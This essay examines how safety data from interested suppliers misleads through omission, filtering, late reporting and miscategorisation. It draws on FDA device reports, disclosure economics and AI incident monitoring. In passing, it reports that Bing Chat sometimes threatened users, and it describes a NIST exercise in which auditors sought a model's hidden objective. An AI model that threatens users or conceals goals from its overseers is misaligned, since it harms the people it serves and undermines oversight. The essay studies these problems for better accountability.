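# Safety data supplied by parties with a stake in the outcome

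## How can safety data mislead when nothing in it is false?

People use safety data, such as injury reports, test results, lists of software flaws and accounts of accidents, to judge how often a product fails and how much harm the failures do. Much of this data comes from interested suppliers, which are people or organisations that gain or lose depending on what others conclude from it. Makers of medical devices report injuries linked to their own devices, drug companies run trials of their own drugs, and AI developers test their own models and publish the results. Such a supplier can mislead people without writing anything false, usually through selective reporting, which means passing on some results or events and leaving out others because of what they show.

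Surgical staplers, which cut and seal tissue during operations, are a clear example. If a stapler fails to seal a major blood vessel, the patient can bleed to death. The US regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), keeps a public database of medical device failures called MAUDE. In 2016, MAUDE received 84 reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions. That year, nearly 10,000 more reports of stapler malfunctions went to a second database that only the FDA could read, according to KFF Health News' *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices*.

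Makers of surgical staplers could lawfully keep most malfunction reports out of MAUDE, the FDA's public database. In 2000 the FDA had begun letting makers of exempted devices send a periodic spreadsheet instead of individual reports, because its reviewers were receiving thousands of near-identical reports a month. Even if all 84 public stapler reports for the year were accurate, a surgeon who relied on them would have undercounted that year's reported failures by a factor of more than a hundred. Douglas Kwazneski, a surgeon who had seen a stapler lock up during an appendix operation, searched MAUDE and found nothing on the problem. He then surveyed leading surgeons, and more than two-thirds had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had. *56K surgical stapler malfunctions were hidden from public*, in Becker's Hospital Review, cites FDA figures showing more than 56,000 hidden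 malfunctions between 2011 and 2018.

### From event to use

A failure enters the statistics only if several people act on it. Azaroff, Levenstein and Wegman (2002), in *Occupational Injury and Illness Surveillance*, described this process for American workplace injuries as a series of filters, a model they took from Australian research. A worker has to notice an injury, connect it with the job and decide that reporting it is worth the risk. A supervisor has to accept the claim and log it, and the national survey has to sample that log. Some cases drop out at every filter, and those that remain tend to be more severe.

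The losses compound, so if six filters each let through 80% of cases, about 26% reach the end, though nobody has hidden more than a fifth of what they saw. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar sequence for AI. For a harm to enter a database, somebody must detect it, attribute it to an AI system, record it and disclose it, and the report must then be picked up and judged to be within the database's scope.

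A supplier with a stake in the outcome can influence safety data at every stage, starting before any failure has happened, when it decides where to look and which tests to run. A developer that never tests a model for some kind of misuse will have no bad result to disclose. Results also depend on how much effort testers put into red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system fail in order to find its weaknesses) and elicitation (trying to draw out the best performance a model is capable of). An afternoon of half-hearted red-teaming can turn up no failures, and the developer can report that result accurately. Honest monitoring also misses things. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of failures in generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

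A failure that someone notices may still go unrecorded. Azaroff and colleagues describe a study of 98 employees at several industrial sites. More than 85% had work-related injuries or illnesses, and 30% had lost time or faced work restrictions because of them, yet fewer than 5% had officially reported a problem. The employees said they feared being disciplined or labelled complainers. There was also a company goal of no reported injuries, with rewards for low numbers. Few workers will file reports under such a scheme, so management has no need to suppress them.

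Safety data can also mislead through the way injuries are classified and grouped. At a plastic moulding plant that US safety inspectors cited in 1997, the human resources manager counted an injury as recordable only if it required hospitalisation, cost more than $200 to treat or led to three doctor's appointments. Managers at a baseball cap factory added new injuries to reports of old ones. Similarly, the FDA allowed makers of pelvic mesh, an implant that supports the pelvic organs, to file one public "injury" report with a spreadsheet attached. One such spreadsheet listed 1,175 injuries alleged in lawsuits.

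The same counting problem exists for AI. In the broad sense, an AI incident is an event, including one during development, in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. The European Union's AI Act requires reporting of "serious incidents", a narrower category that excludes near misses. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a recurring failure should count as one incident or many. A supplier that makes this choice itself can change the total considerably.

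Reports can be late or absent. Under the stapler exemption, the spreadsheets came every quarter, half-year or year, and an outsider who asked for the details could wait up to two years. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) give the example of Microsoft's Bing Chat, announced in February 2023, which sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report on its cause. Most public records cannot fill such gaps because they depend on passive surveillance, which means waiting for reports of safety problems instead of searching records for them. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) note that public databases of AI incidents hold only what someone has publicly reported or voluntarily submitted. Mengesha and colleagues expect these databases to catch sudden, dramatic harms to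 English-speaking victims and to miss slow, diffuse ones, such as a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where no journalist covers it.

Suppliers can still influence how decision-makers see safety data after it is published, because somebody has to present it to them. A consultant to device companies told KFF Health News that sales representatives could print out only the public reports when they tried to win over a doctor. A developer can frame a result by choosing what to compare it with, or by giving a percentage improvement without the starting level. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) scored 20 evaluation reports on AI models for the context they gave, from 0 for none to 2 for comprehensive. The average score was 0.86 overall and 0.15 for how the evaluators were chosen and paid, which readers need to know to judge the evaluators' independence.

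All of this can happen without a plan to deceive. Azaroff and colleagues also list untrained record-keepers and a lack of communication between departments among the reasons injuries go unrecorded. An outsider cannot tell whether an injury was left out through neglect or on purpose.

### Fabrication and half-truths

Fabrication means inventing a result, and falsification means altering a real one. Both produce false statements, which an investigator can check against laboratory notebooks, hospital files or server logs. This check doesn't work for omissions, because there is no false statement to compare with the records.

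Surveys suggest that far fewer scientists invent data than engage in other questionable research practices. *How Many Scientists Fabricate and Falsify Research?* (Fanelli, 2009) pooled earlier surveys and found that about 2% of scientists admitted to having fabricated, falsified or modified data at least once, while up to 33.7% admitted to other questionable practices. *Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors*, a later survey of 6,813 academic researchers in the Netherlands, used a questioning method that protects individual respondents and found higher figures. Over three years, 4.3% had fabricated data and 4.2% had falsified it, while 51.3% had frequently engaged in at least one questionable practice. These percentages come from academics describing themselves and don't carry over to a company's safety staff, who work under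 different pressures, but invention is probably the rarer problem there too.

In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court held that investors cannot sue a company under the main rule against misleading statements for leaving required information out of its filings, unless the omission makes something the company did say misleading. Justice Sonia Sotomayor's opinion, quoted by SCOTUSblog, gives the example of a child who has eaten a whole cake. Keeping quiet about it is a pure omission, while telling the parents that there was dessert is a half-truth. By that test, a stapler maker that used its exemption and kept quiet had made a pure omission, but a sales representative who handed over the public reports as though they were the full record was telling a half-truth. The ruling covers only statements to investors, and safety regulators can impose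 their own reporting duties.

In theory, readers can protect themselves by treating silence as bad news, which gives every supplier except the worst a reason to disclose. Economists call this unravelling. It only works if readers can verify the disclosures, and some safety claims are closer to cheap talk, meaning statements that are easy to make and that nobody can check.

### Numerator and denominator

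A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of uses, tests or trials they came from. In an imaginary comparison of two infusion pumps, pump A has 30 reported failures and pump B has 60. Both counts are correct, and they make A look safer. But if hospitals used A 10,000 times and B 60,000 times, A had 3 reported failures per 1,000 uses and B had 1, so B looks safer. If A's maker reports every failure and B's maker reports only one in four, B actually failed 240 times, or 4 times per 1,000 uses, so A is safer.

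The arithmetic behind the example is

reported failures = uses × failure rate × share of failures reported.

For pump B, that is 60,000 × 0.004 × 0.25 = 60. Someone who sees only the 60 cannot work out the other three numbers, and a change in any one of them could raise the 60 to 120.

Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate reported incidents, total harm and the rate of harm when they studied how often chatbots encourage, or fail to discourage, suicide and self-harm among American users who bring up the subject. They found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025 in a monitor of AI incidents that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs from news stories. After they removed duplicates and general articles, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. They estimated from other sources that conversations in which users sought support on these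 matters rose from about 4 million to 12 million, and that those in which the chatbot responded badly rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million. Database entries had risen more than ninefold and total harm about 1.7 times, while the rate of bad responses had fallen from 60% to about 33%.

That fall deserves some suspicion. The number of conversations cancels out of the rate, so the whole improvement comes from the shares of good and bad responses, which the researchers inferred from figures OpenAI published about its own models. They applied those shares to every company's chatbots, although OpenAI's share of users was shrinking and Google had released no comparable figures for Gemini. Their uncertainty model gave a 59% probability that use was rising while harm per conversation fell. A supplier with a stake in the result can influence a rate through its denominator as well as its numerator,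 and here OpenAI had supplied most of the data for both.

### Which way the stakes run

Manufacturers usually benefit when few failures are reported, because failures reduce sales and attract regulators and lawsuits. Individual employees often have a stake too. In 1987, the US National Academy of Sciences found that several of the country's largest corporations were wilfully underreporting injuries. The reasons included avoiding inspections, rivalry between plants, and supervisors' performance evaluations.

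Other suppliers benefit when the data show many failures or serious ones. A researcher who is paid a bounty for each vulnerability (a software flaw that an attacker could use) has a reason to report one flaw as three or to rate it as critical. A security vendor sells more protection when threats look worse. Competitors benefit from a rival's bad record, and litigants need to show an injury and a cause. In medicine, an adverse event is a harm that follows the use of a drug or device, whether or not the product caused it, so a count of these reports can overstate the danger as easily as a filtered record can understate it.

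An AI developer can benefit from high scores on some tests and low scores on others, sometimes reported on the same page. The system card, also called a model card or model report, is where a developer reports the tests and safeguards of a model it releases. Customers look for high scores on useful work such as programming, while regulators and critics look for low scores on dangerous abilities such as breaking into computer systems, which draw on many of the same skills. A developer therefore has reason to work hard to bring out the model's full ability on the programming tests and less hard on the hacking tests, and could report both results truthfully.

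Suppliers' interests can also affect the data used to build a model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train models partly on preference labels, which are human judgements of which of two answers is better. A person who supplies the labels may want a model that leans a particular way. Researchers call a method strategyproof if no supplier can gain by misreporting.

A stake in the outcome can be hard to see. Casper and colleagues found that an article calling for evidence-based AI policy did not disclose that five of its seventeen authors had ties to for-profit companies. Casper and colleagues were themselves arguing for more regulation, which is a position, though not a financial interest.

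Safety data often has to come from a supplier with something to gain, because the maker is often the only party that holds it. The maker receives the complaints, keeps the test records and knows how many people use the product, which is needed to calculate a complaint rate. A March 2026 report on monitoring AI systems after release by NIST, the US standards institute, drew on three workshops and 87 papers to explain why this kind of data isn't shared. Much of it is proprietary. Activity logs can contain personal data that a company may not lawfully share without consent, and promises to business customers can also prevent sharing. Workshop participants also complained of a "lack of incentives to report incidents".

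Outside assessment, in which people the developer does not employ examine its model or conduct, is also limited by what the developer shares. NIST describes an exercise in which several teams looked for a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without that access failed. Developers lack some information too, since a company that builds a product on their model may never tell them how people use it. But the developer usually starts with far more information than anyone else, and it decides how much of it to share.

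## What should a reader infer from a supplier's silence?

The optimistic view, known as unravelling, is that customers and regulators treat a supplier's silence as bad news, so suppliers publish their data. The two standard statements of this view appeared in 1981.

### How unravelling works

Grossman's (1981) *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* explains the argument with boxes of apples. A box can hold up to 100 apples, and the seller knows how many are inside but can't lie about it because the buyer can count them later. If the label reads "at least six apples", the buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have got a better price by claiming seven. By the same reasoning, the buyer should conclude that a box with no label is empty.

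Suppose a test scores products from 0 (least safe) to 1 (safest), with all scores equally likely. Every supplier has run the test and wants readers to think its product is safe. If no supplier published its score, readers would assume the average, 0.5, for each product, so any supplier with a higher score would gain by publishing. The suppliers still silent would then average 0.25, so those above 0.25 would have a reason to publish too. That would lower the average of the remaining silent suppliers to 0.125, and the process would continue until only a supplier with a score of 0 had nothing to gain by publishing.

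Grossman's buyers need no experience with the seller, because they infer what silence means from the seller's motives. Grossman even assumed a monopolist who would never deal with the buyer again, the kind of seller with the most to gain from hiding a defect. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can report or conceal each one but can't misreport any. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism", and the salesman's best strategy is full disclosure.

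The argument assumes that readers can check whatever a supplier publishes, that publishing costs nothing, that readers know the supplier has the evidence, and that they draw the right conclusion when the supplier doesn't publish it. If any of these assumptions fails, some suppliers can keep bad results to themselves.

### Claims that nobody can check

Grossman gave the example of a doctor who tells a patient, "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world". This is cheap talk: the patient can't check the claim, and any other doctor could make it, so it shouldn't change the patient's mind. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much cheap talk can convey when a sender knows something and a receiver has to act on it.

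If the sender and receiver want exactly the same thing, the sender can report precisely and the receiver can believe it. If the sender would like the receiver's estimate to be slightly too high, the receiver can't trust precise reports, because believing them would give the sender a reason to exaggerate. Rough categories such as "low" and "high" can still be credible, since a sender in the low category could exaggerate only by claiming "high", which may raise the estimate more than it wants. As their interests diverge, fewer categories remain credible, and eventually the messages convey nothing.

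Suppose a supplier always wants its product to look as safe as possible, whatever the truth. Readers learn nothing from its statement that it takes safety seriously, or from the lack of one, because even the maker of the most dangerous product would publish that statement. Preference labels used to train AI models raise a similar difficulty, since nobody can verify the opinions they record.

A supplier that can't prove the quality of its product can still offer a warranty if everyone can observe failures afterwards. A carmaker, for example, can promise to pay if the car breaks down. Grossman showed that if buyers dislike risk and can't affect the chance of a breakdown, even a monopolist will offer a complete warranty, because buyers would take anything less as a sign of poor quality. He was surprised that sellers don't use warranties more often. People can buy theft insurance, for example,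 but not from the company that sells them a burglar alarm.

### Suppliers who may have no evidence

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information that wouldn't harm their firm's business if released. One answer is that investors can't tell whether a silent manager is hiding something or has nothing to report. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, developed this into a model in which managers can hide some bad news even though all investors reason correctly.

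The 0-to-1 scale shows how it works. Suppose now that a supplier has a test result only with probability q, and that a supplier without one has no way to prove it. Suppliers publish any score above some threshold t and keep quiet about lower ones. The silent group then contains the share 1 − q of suppliers who have no result, whose products average 0.5, and the share qt who are hiding one, whose products average t/2. Readers value a silent supplier's product at the average of this mixture:

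value of silence = [(1 − q)/2 + q t²/2] / [(1 − q) + q t].

A supplier whose score is exactly t must do equally well by publishing, which earns it t, and by keeping quiet, which earns it the value of silence. Setting the two equal and rearranging gives

q t²/2 + (1 − q) t = (1 − q)/2.

This is the special case of an equation from Jung and Kwon in which all scores are equally likely, and its solution is t = √(1 − q) / (1 + √(1 − q)). *Why managers with low forecast precision select high disclosure intensity* (Gietzmann and Ostaszewski, 2012) restates the general equation.

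| Probability of having a result (q) | Threshold (t) | Suppliers who stay silent | Silent suppliers who are hiding a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

When half of suppliers have a result, those who do can hide the worst 41% of scores, because a reader can't tell whether a silent supplier has a bad result or none at all. Even if only one supplier in a hundred has no result, the others can still hide about the worst 9%.

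Readers who know q aren't fooled on average, because they lower their estimate for silent suppliers from 0.5 to t. But they still misjudge individual products. When q is 0.9, they give the same estimate of 0.24 to a supplier that withheld a score of 0.02 and to one that never ran the test and whose product may be excellent.

A regulator that can't tell whether a company ran a test is in this position. Treating silence as concealment punishes companies that have nothing to report, but not doing so lets companies with bad results pass for them. The unravelling argument applies again if the regulator can establish that the company ran the test, even without seeing the result, for instance because the company had to register the test beforehand. Partial knowledge also helps. *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, a later paper by Dye, found in a model that the threshold below which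 firms withhold information falls as investors become more likely to know whether a firm has received it.

In this model, a good reputation doesn't make a supplier's silence less suspicious. Smith shows in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* that if quality follows a bell curve, a firm's expected quality doesn't affect its chance of disclosing. A firm with a record of good products therefore withholds evidence as often as one with a record of poor products, provided both are equally likely to have it.

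Concealment can come to light later. Jung and Kwon consider a case in which investors learn bad news from another source, and the manager then releases information showing that matters aren't as bad as the investors feared. The timing suggests that the manager already had the information but had judged it too poor to publish.

Readers also have to know which evidence is missing. To Grossman, disclosure laws seemed useful when a buyer doesn't know what to ask, as with a house that could have many hidden defects. Outsiders won't hold a missing result against a supplier if none of them has thought of the test. This is a particular problem with new AI models, because outsiders are still discovering how these models fail.

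### When publishing is expensive

A company that publishes safety data may have to pay for an audit, and it may help its competitors or the people suing it. Robert Verrecchia added a fixed cost of disclosure, c, to the theory in 1983. As Smith sets out the model, a supplier publishes only if its result beats the value of silence by at least c, so the threshold T satisfies

T − c = the average of all results below T.

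If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, those below the publishing threshold T average T/2. A supplier at the threshold gains nothing by publishing, so T is twice the publishing cost c. If publishing costs 0.1, suppliers with scores below 0.2 don't publish, and readers value their products at 0.1. If it costs 0.3, scores below 0.6 stay hidden, including some that are better than average, and if it costs 0.5, nobody publishes.

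Silence is weaker evidence of a bad result when publishing is expensive. In Verrecchia's model, a supplier with an above-average result may stay silent because publishing isn't worth the money. In Dye's model, that supplier would publish, because the threshold for publishing is always below the average.

A reader has to judge which explanation fits the silence. Smith suggests the cost model for cases where managers plainly have the information, such as companies that black out parts of contracts in their regulatory filings. Dye's model suits cases such as drug trials, whose results reach the company at times outsiders don't know. Smith also notes that managers publish bad news more often than these models can explain, perhaps because they fear lawsuits or want a reputation for being forthcoming. Verrecchia (2001), in *Essays on Disclosure*, described disclosure research as a collection of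 highly stylised models with no unifying theory.

When disclosure is costly, adding a supplier can leave the reader worse off. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, found that in this case more disclosure by one supplier can weaken another's reason to disclose.

### Readers who don't suspect silence

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the theory in a laboratory. One player, the sender, saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it truthfully or say nothing. Another player, the receiver, then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more for higher guesses. In theory, every sender with a number above 1 should reveal it, and a receiver who hears nothing should guess 1.

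The senders revealed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones. Many receivers weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. On average, the senders accurately predicted how receivers would respond, and how much they withheld depended strongly on those predictions.

Suppliers can keep some results hidden even if only a minority of readers are trusting. Suppose, on the 0-to-1 scale, that every supplier has a result and can publish it for free, but a share n of readers take silence to mean an average product, while the rest reason correctly. If suppliers care about the average estimate across all readers, they will withhold every score below n/(1 + n). They hide the worst sixth of results if one reader in five is trusting, and the worst third if half are.

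Regulators see many cases and may learn to be suspicious of silence, so they may not behave like the laboratory players. Ordinary customers probably have less chance to learn than the players did, because they rarely find out what the supplier of a device or an AI model left out. A VoxEU column on the experiment recommended that policymakers help customers interpret silence. Printing "not reported" beside a supplier's name in a comparison table would be an easy way to start.

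### Whether a duty to disclose discourages testing

Grossman argued that a law requiring suppliers to publish what they know adds nothing when disclosure is free and lying is already illegal. He also argued that it can do harm, because a company that fears lawsuits over omissions may release so much material that buyers can't find the parts that matter. He advised "extreme caution" in extending this conclusion to cases where disclosure is costly.

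Another objection is that suppliers also choose whether to gather information. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, analysed sellers who make that choice, and Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, applied the idea to dangerous products. When disclosure is voluntary, a firm that runs a test can publish a good result and withhold a bad one. On the 0-to-1 scale with q at 0.5, a firm without a result gets an estimate of 0.41. A firm with a result gets its own score or 0.41, whichever is higher, which averages 0.59. The test is worth the difference, about 0.17, so a firm will run it if it costs less than that.

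That gain disappears if firms must publish every result. Readers then know that a silent firm hasn't tested, so they value its product at 0.5. A firm that tests can also expect an average score of 0.5, so it gains nothing by paying for a test and doesn't run one. The duty makes firms reveal results they already hold, but it can also lead them to test less. Polinsky and Shavell concluded that society could be better off with voluntary disclosure if the lost testing matters more than the hidden results.

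This only works under certain conditions:

- The law requires firms to disclose what they know but doesn't require them to test.
- Readers don't hold a lack of testing against a firm.
- The firm has little use for the results itself, for example to fix the product before selling it.
- The firm doesn't have to pay in full for the harm its product causes.

Polinsky and Shavell examined the last of these in detail. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm its product causes no matter how careful it was. Customers who expect full compensation have no reason to pay less for a risky product, so the firm gains nothing by hiding the risk. Mandatory and voluntary disclosure therefore lead to the same outcome. Strict liability works like Grossman's complete warranty, except that the law imposes it. Under a negligence rule, where a firm pays only if it was careless, a duty to disclose can still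 discourage testing.

AI developers run many tests to improve their models and would keep running them under any disclosure rule. A duty to disclose results is more likely to discourage tests that could embarrass the developer without helping it build a better model. Lawmakers can avoid this by requiring developers to run the tests as well as disclose the results, as drug regulators do before they approve a medicine.

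### Choosing which results to show

Milgrom also analysed a case in which the salesman holds N pieces of data but the buyer can take in only k of them. The salesman reports the k most favourable. The buyer expects this and assumes that every unreported piece is no better than the worst reported one. This defence depends on the buyer knowing N, and Milgrom left open what happens when the buyer can't verify N.

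*Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) shows that a reader can learn more or less from the best results in a larger set than from the same number of results drawn at random, depending on the kind of random error in the data. Suppose a developer runs a safety test ten times and publishes only the best score. The scores vary independently around the model's true score in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points. On average, the best of ten is about 7.7 points too high. A reader who knows about the other nine runs can subtract 7.7, and the remaining error has a standard deviation of about 2.9 points, compared with 5 for a single run chosen at random and 1.6 for the average of all ten.

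If random error occasionally produces extreme scores, the comparison can reverse, because the best of many runs is then more likely to be a freak result. In either case, the correction depends on the number of runs. In the bell-curve example, the best of two runs is about 2.8 points too high on average, and the best of a hundred is about 12.5 too high. A reader who sees one published score can't tell how much to subtract. If readers could check the number of runs, unravelling would apply to that number as well. Developers with few runs would publish the number, and readers could assume that the others had run many.

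## What happens when device makers report their own products' failures?

US law requires a medical device manufacturer that learns of a serious failure to report it to the FDA, which publishes most of these reports in its MAUDE database. But the manufacturer judges whether an event meets the legal test for reporting, chooses how to classify it and, in practice, decides when to send the report.

### Who has to report, and when

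Manufacturers, importers and "user facilities" such as hospitals must report adverse events, and doctors and patients can choose to. A hospital must report deaths to both the FDA and the manufacturer, but it normally reports serious injuries only to the manufacturer, which then reports them to the FDA. More than 95% of the reports in MAUDE come from manufacturers, according to *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data* (Schneider, 2025).

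eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* requires a manufacturer to report a death or serious injury that its device may have caused or contributed to. An injury is serious if it threatens the patient's life, causes permanent damage or needs treatment to prevent such damage. The manufacturer must also report a malfunction, meaning a failure to perform to specification, if a recurrence would be likely to cause or contribute to death or serious injury. When an infusion pump stops with no patient attached, for example, nobody is hurt, but the manufacturer has to predict what would happen if it stopped again.

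A manufacturer must file a report within 30 calendar days after any of its employees acquires information that reasonably suggests a reportable event. It must also investigate the cause and ask the hospital for missing details. The deadline is five working days if the manufacturer needs to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health, or if the FDA has asked for faster reports. *Global pharmacovigilance reporting* (2026) gives stricter deadlines for the European Union, with 10 days for incidents that led to death and 15 for most other serious incidents.

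The FDA adds new reports to its MAUDE database every month, after removing trade secrets and personal details. The agency's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* warns readers not to use the reports to calculate failure rates or compare devices, partly because MAUDE has no figures on how often people use each device.

### Late reports

Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues (2025), in *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers*, checked how often manufacturers meet the 30-day deadline. They examined the 4,432,548 initial reports that the FDA received from 3,028 manufacturers between September 2019 and December 2022. For each report, they counted the days from when the manufacturer said it had learned of the event to when the FDA received the report.

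Manufacturers filed 71.0% of the reports on time, 4.5% after 31 to 180 days and 9.1% after more than 180 days. The remaining 15.5% had missing or invalid dates, such as an FDA receipt date earlier than the date the manufacturer learned of the event. The BMJ Group, whose journal published the study, stated in a press release that over 1.2 million reports missed the deadline. That figure includes the 685,094 reports without usable dates, some of which may have been on time. Of the reports with usable dates, 600,497 (16%) were late.

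| Type of event | Reports | Known to be late | Share of all reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 13,587 | 1,004 | 7.4% |
| Injury | 1,552,268 | 198,051 | 12.8% |
| Malfunction | 2,866,693 | 401,442 | 14.0% |

Manufacturers were late less often with reports of deaths than with reports of malfunctions. But among reports with usable dates, 22.4% of those on high-risk (class III) devices were late, compared with 6.9% of those on low-risk (class I) devices.

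Three companies accounted for 54.8% of the late reports: Becton Dickinson (25.2%), Medtronic (19.5%) and Dentsply (10.1%). Becton Dickinson told MedTech Dive that it hadn't delayed any customer complaints. It said the reports came from its own review of 2 million service records dating back to 2018, which it linked to a March 2020 inspection. This would explain a large batch of old reports but not necessarily excuse them. The reporting period can begin when any employee learns of a problem, so it may have begun in 2018 if a technician wrote up a dangerous fault that year.

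Other late reports also arrived in batches. A single glucose monitor accounted for 7% of them. Schneider describes how its on-time reports came in steadily, and then all the late ones arrived in the month the company recalled the device. This pattern could mean that the company held reports back until the problem became public, or that it searched its old complaints for the first time after beginning a recall investigation. In AHCJ's *Medical device manufacturers often delay reporting adverse safety events, study says* (2025), Everhart said that manufacturers might be sitting on information, "maybe not in a nefarious way". Whatever the motive, late filing breaks the rule and leaves doctors without the information.

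The study probably understates late reporting because manufacturers supply the date from which lateness is measured. A company that enters too late a date can appear to have reported on time, and one that leaves the field blank can't be shown to be late. Events that companies never report are also missing from the count of late reports.

### Guidant and Philips

Prosecutors can obtain a company's internal records, so they can learn more about its motives than researchers can. Guidant made implantable defibrillators, which use a shock to correct a dangerously irregular heartbeat. In 2002 it learned that one model, the Ventak Prizm 2 DR, could short-circuit when a shock was needed. Guidant changed the design but told the FDA that the change didn't affect safety or effectiveness. The public learned of the defect in 2005, after a 21-year-old patient had died.

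Guidant pleaded guilty to two misdemeanours, one for the misleading report and the other for failing to tell the FDA promptly about a correction to another line of defibrillators. In January 2011, a federal judge in Minnesota ordered it to pay more than $296 million. Neither charge was about a missing injury report. Guidant's engineers knew why the device failed, but no one could have learned the reason from the number of injury reports in MAUDE.

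The dispute in the Philips case is about how the company should have interpreted its complaints. In 2021 Philips recalled more than 15 million sleep apnoea machines and ventilators because the foam that muffled their noise was breaking down. An investigation by the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette and ProPublica, which MedTech Dive summarises, found that Philips had accumulated thousands of adverse event reports before it notified the FDA. Philips has said it assessed complaints about the foam case by case, and its recall notice gave a complaint rate of 0.03% for 2020.

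Assessing complaints one at a time can miss a pattern. A thousand complaints about black specks in breathing tubes suggest a defect, even if no single one suggests a serious injury. A low complaint rate isn't very reassuring here, since the foam was inside the machine and users who inhaled small particles might not have noticed.

### Deaths in other categories

The person who files a report also classifies it as a death, an injury, a malfunction or something else. Lalani and colleagues (2021), in *Reporting of Death in US Food and Drug Administration Medical Device Adverse Event Reports*, looked for deaths filed under other headings. They used software to search almost three decades of MAUDE reports for phrases such as "patient expired" and found 290,141 that appeared to describe a death or serious injury. Reporters had classified 151,145 of these as deaths. The researchers read a random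 sample of 1,000 of the others and found that the patient had died in 23% of them. That suggests about 31,552 deaths were filed in other categories, or 17% of all the deaths the search found.

In an earlier study, *Miscategorization of Deaths in the US Food and Drug Administration Adverse Events Database*, Meier, Wang and colleagues (2019) found similar figures for two heart devices. Reporters had miscategorized 17.5% of patient deaths for the Sapien 3, an artificial heart valve, and 24.7% for the MitraClip, which treats a leaking heart valve.

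These categories affect who reads the reports. Lalani and colleagues state that the FDA routinely reviews every report only in the death category, although the FDA says in its description of MAUDE that it reviews all reports. Either way, researchers and journalists who filter the database by category will miss the misfiled deaths.

Some of the 31,552 reports were classified correctly. According to the FDA, a report can mention a death without belonging in the death category if the reporter doesn't believe the device was or may have been a factor. If a patient with a faulty glucose monitor dies in a car crash, "malfunction" may be the right label. But Lalani and colleagues note that the FDA requires the reporter to choose "death" when the cause of death is unknown. Their 17% covers both situations, so it probably overstates the share of deaths that reporters misfiled. The reporter who decides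 whether the device may have played a part, though, usually works for its manufacturer.

The study's software came from Device Events, according to MedTech Dive. The company's business is analysing FDA device data, so it has something to gain if the database's own categories prove unreliable.

### Reports outside the public database

The exemption that kept stapler reports out of MAUDE was part of a programme called alternative summary reporting. When Jeff Shuren, who ran the FDA's device centre, announced the programme's end in 2019, he said it had begun in 1997, not 2000. By 2019 the FDA had granted 108 exemptions.

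Shuren's *Statement on agency's efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting* said that the programme covered well-known risks, many of them already described in the product's labelling, and that it left staff free to look for new ones. Brennan (2019) reported in *FDA Releases 20 Years of Data on Medical Device Adverse Event Reports* that the programme excluded deaths except in limited circumstances.

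That may suit the FDA's reviewers, but it works less well for a doctor choosing between products, who may know that a type of failure exists but not how common it is. Outsiders also couldn't see if a familiar risk started to happen twice as often, which would be important news. In June 2019 the FDA released more than 6 million hidden reports, according to the ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists. FDA disclosures had already shown that breast implant makers alone had reported more than 350,000 apparent injuries in summaries.

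In 2017 the FDA began requiring manufacturers to file a public "companion" report with the number of events in each summary. Under a newer voluntary programme, manufacturers can still report some malfunctions in quarterly summaries, but not deaths or serious injuries. These summaries appear in MAUDE. Because one summary can cover several events, anyone who counts entries without checking the field for the number of events will get too low a total.

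In March 2026 the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System, a single system for reports on all the products it regulates. It planned to move device reports there and replace MAUDE by the end of May, but in July *Capitol Forum Analysis of June MAUDE Data* (2026) still described MAUDE as a database updated monthly. The new system is meant to publish reports as they arrive, which would shorten the FDA's part of the delay but not the time manufacturers take to submit reports.

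### Devices that use AI

Makers of medical devices that use AI report failures under the same rules. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, examined 823 of these devices and found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Two products, a system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of them. The researchers cautioned that these may not be the worst products, since their makers may be more diligent about reporting. A platform for remotely monitoring patients' heart rates had only two reports, but both involved a failure to send emergency alerts to the right people.

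The reports on AI devices were less complete than those on other devices. Of these reports, 73% omitted whether the person who raised the problem was a health professional, compared with 43% for devices in general. None of the AI device reports gave the location of the event. Some events were wrongly categorized in a way that made the product look worse. For example, both recorded deaths were apparently unrelated to the device. HeartFlow, which makes software for analysing heart scans, reported an injury after a patient with a serious heart problem received a false negative, then traced the error to one of its analysts.

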